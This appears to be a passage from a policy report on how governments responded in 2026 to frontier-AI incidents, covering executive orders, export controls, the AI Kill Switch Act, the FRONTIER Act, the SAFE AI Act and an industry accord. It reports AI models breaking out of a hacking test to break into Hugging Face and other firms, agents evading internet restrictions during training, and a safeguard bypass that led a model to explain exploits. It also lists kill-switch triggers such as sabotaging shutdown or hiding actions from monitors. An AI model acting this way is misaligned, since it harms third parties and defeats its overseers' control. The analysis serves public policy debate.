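Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells federal agencies to strengthen their own computer defences and help find software flaws. It also gives them 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the framework covers. Developers who take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order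 states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises compulsory licensing.

The order names no model or incident, so the case that Mythos prompted it rests on the reports from inside the White House, the timing, and the order's focus on hacking. The administration might have acted anyway once other companies' models caught up, but that would better explain a later order than one signed within two months of the Mythos announcement. Mythos was probably the main reason the order existed by June, while lobbying and fear of China explain why it was so weak.

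### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order that said it did not create a licensing requirement, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everybody. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

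*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation of the government's action. Anthropic said researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model would identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The government acted after learning of their report. If this account is right, the report led directly to the government's action, and the department could act without drafting anything new because it used a power it already had.

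Officials might have treated another company more leniently. In 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". On 30 April 2026, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. These disputes do not show that the export controls were a punishment, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

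The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The ban came quickly, but export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and it has no standard for deciding when a model's safeguards are good enough for the model to return.

### A kill switch drafted before the break-in became public

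On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the break-in and the June export controls and says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

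The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The attack was still under way that day, and Hugging Face did not disclose it until three days later. The draft therefore predates the disclosure, although the bill looks like a response to the accident.

So the break-in cannot have inspired the bill, though it gave the sponsors a vivid example and may have affected when they introduced it. The export controls are a more likely inspiration, since they came a month before the draft and the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Their bill would give the government explicit power to do something similar.

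The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

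1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

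After such an incident, the department could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

Three of the four triggers require no harm, which makes the bill stricter in that respect than California's SB 53. But all four apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the government's new emergency power. The reporting duty uses the same definition.

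That reading is plausible, though a court might disagree. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has reached the open internet is no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that its models were still trying to solve the test problems, and the bill does not define "other structured testing".

There is good reason to exclude some test behaviour from reporting, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a company that had to report every provoked lie might run fewer tests. California's narrower exception covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it.

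The bill might have been more useful for the May incident, which its sponsors did not know about, when OpenAI's agents evaded internet restrictions during a training task rather than a test. If that counted as pursuing an unintended goal, OpenAI would have had to report it to the department within 15 days of noticing it, by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. But its staff would have had to recognise the event as reportable. The public would not have seen the report, because the bill exempts companies' confidential information from disclosure.

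The bill would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and could widen them, but the bill gives it no power to widen the definition of an incident.

The text that the sponsors posted a week after Hugging Face's disclosure still contained the testing exclusion. The break-in seems to have changed their argument for the bill more than its content. On 6 August, after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins of their own, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*).

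### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act also arrived in the week of OpenAI's announcement, and its origins also predated that week. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reported that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's rules with those of the states. The draft's definition of a safety incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers.

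The draft became *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 22 July. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold in California's SB 53. Stricter duties depend on how much a company spends on AI development, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that kept all its models in-house could therefore fall under this bill, though not under the AI Kill Switch Act.

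Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately and with no end date, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish. The bill also left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The break-in at Hugging Face prompted at least one attempt to change the FRONTIER Act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had helped release the June draft, asked for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

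By December, Trahan had a revised version that no longer overrode stronger state laws, but Obernolte had not formally signed on. The summer's incidents may have made it harder to defend weakening the states' rules, but ARI and others had been arguing against weakening them anyway.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a smaller bill, has a much clearer origin. It would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. In that statement, from July, over 1,300 people who work at leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In this case, a warning from insiders led to a bill about progress inside laboratories without an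 accident happening first.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Senate talks

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety reported that public attention to AI risk had surged.

On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff wrote about that week's warnings from experts and executives and developers' loss of control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Three days later, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter, published by ARI (2026), cites the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" without naming anyone.

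*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A bill that far along must have been in preparation before September, so Coxon may have added pressure to the talks but probably did not start them. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, overridden state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models.

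Senate talks on an AI safety bill, led by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said they did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The two senators had worked together on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so personal hostility probably does not explain the failure. The new bill was far broader and would have put duties on some of the country's richest companies. It would also have taken powers from the states, which the coalition's letter had asked senators not to do, and more public alarm could not settle that disagreement over who should regulate AI.

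### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House announced a second executive order and an accord with AI companies on the day news of the stalled talks broke. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which contained four commitments without dates.

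Several factors help explain the accord. Models from three of the six companies had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and Coxon's warning was recent. A voluntary agreement also suited both sides, because the White House could show that it was acting and the companies had reason to prefer their own promises to a law that could block their models.

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which began work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Federal agencies published their voluntary reporting guidance the same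 week.

The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

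A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted outside evaluators by November, so the pledge may make more difference at the other four companies.

### Three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

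| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test the models? | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests before internal use, and possible limits on the speed of AI progress |

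The SAFE AI Act shows the influence of the July break-ins most clearly. When its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). In line with that complaint, the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would require evaluators to test a model before the company could use it internally. The June executive order and the AI Kill Switch Act, both written before the break-ins became public, focus on models that outsiders use.

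The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models may improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. They consider the Act the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself.

Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028, two years after the break-in at Hugging Face. Congress took over 19 months from the original harm to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. At that pace, most of this bill would not apply until the second half of 2029.

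The SAFE AI Act is unlikely to become law in January 2027. The current Congress ends early that month, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but it has only one Republican sponsor and President Trump has preferred voluntary agreements.

AI companies also have proposals ready. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and feared that it could prevent stronger rules later (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). When a policy window opens, the bill that is ready may therefore come from the company whose model caused the alarm.

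### How far each response had moved

| Response | Was it older than the event? | Did its authors cite the event? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order, after Mythos Preview | Probably not | Not in its text | In force, but voluntary for developers |
| Export controls, after Amazon's report on Fable 5 | No, though the legal power was | Yes, according to Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June |
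| AI Kill Switch Act, after the July break-in | Yes, its draft predates disclosure | Yes | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, after the July break-in | Yes, it grew from a June draft | One supporter did, when he proposed a change | Revised, not law |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, after the employees' statement | Probably not | Yes | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act, after the summer's incidents | Probably not | Yes | Discussion draft |

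Government attention increased the most and the fastest, with a congressional summons and demands for records within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Proposals became much more ambitious between June and December. The executive branch acted quickly, but apart from the export controls, it has mostly asked companies to act voluntarily.

In the United States, only states have binding laws specific to frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a policy research organisation (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). California's law was in effect before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the events of 2026 cannot have caused it.

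### The EU, Britain and China

The European Union already had binding rules for general-purpose models, so its AI Office could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic under existing law. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI became law less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, but the Commission had proposed it eight months earlier, so the break-in cannot have been the reason for it.

Britain had people who could test frontier models themselves, and its AI Security Institute found one of the summer's incidents through such testing. In the spring, American officials considered copying a British review process in which several public bodies would check models against safety standards.

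China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require some services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public. Neither they nor the American executive order of June 2026 cover a laboratory's best model if the laboratory uses it only for its own research.

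### Warnings without mass harm

Governments' responses in 2026 are further evidence against the strong form of the fourth premise. Events inside laboratories alarmed officials more than the two large hacking campaigns that used released Claude models, even though those campaigns had real victims. Governments also began to act before a frontier model had caused a mass disaster, which leaves them more time than if they had waited for one.

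But the news reached the public through unreliable routes. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview, Hugging Face noticed it had been attacked, and Coxon gave up his job. If Anthropic had used the model privately without announcing it, there would probably have been no executive order in June.

Anthropic publicised its model's hacking ability, and two months later it temporarily lost the right to sell that model's successors to foreigners. The Amazon report gave the government a specific reason to act, and it should be able to act on such evidence. Even so, a rival with an equally capable model could conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. A duty to report capabilities would reduce this incentive, because candid companies would no longer be the only ones under scrutiny.

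The kind of event also shaped the response. The June order requires tests for hacking ability because Mythos Preview could hack. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at faking research results might never count as a "covered frontier model". The testing in the SAFE AI Act could identify such a model before its developer started using it, if the evaluators knew what to look for.

Frontier AI bills do not have victims campaigning for them, as narrower laws did. Few politicians wanted to oppose Elliston Berry. The break-in at Hugging Face persuaded members of Congress to write bills, but it left no grieving families to press for their passage.
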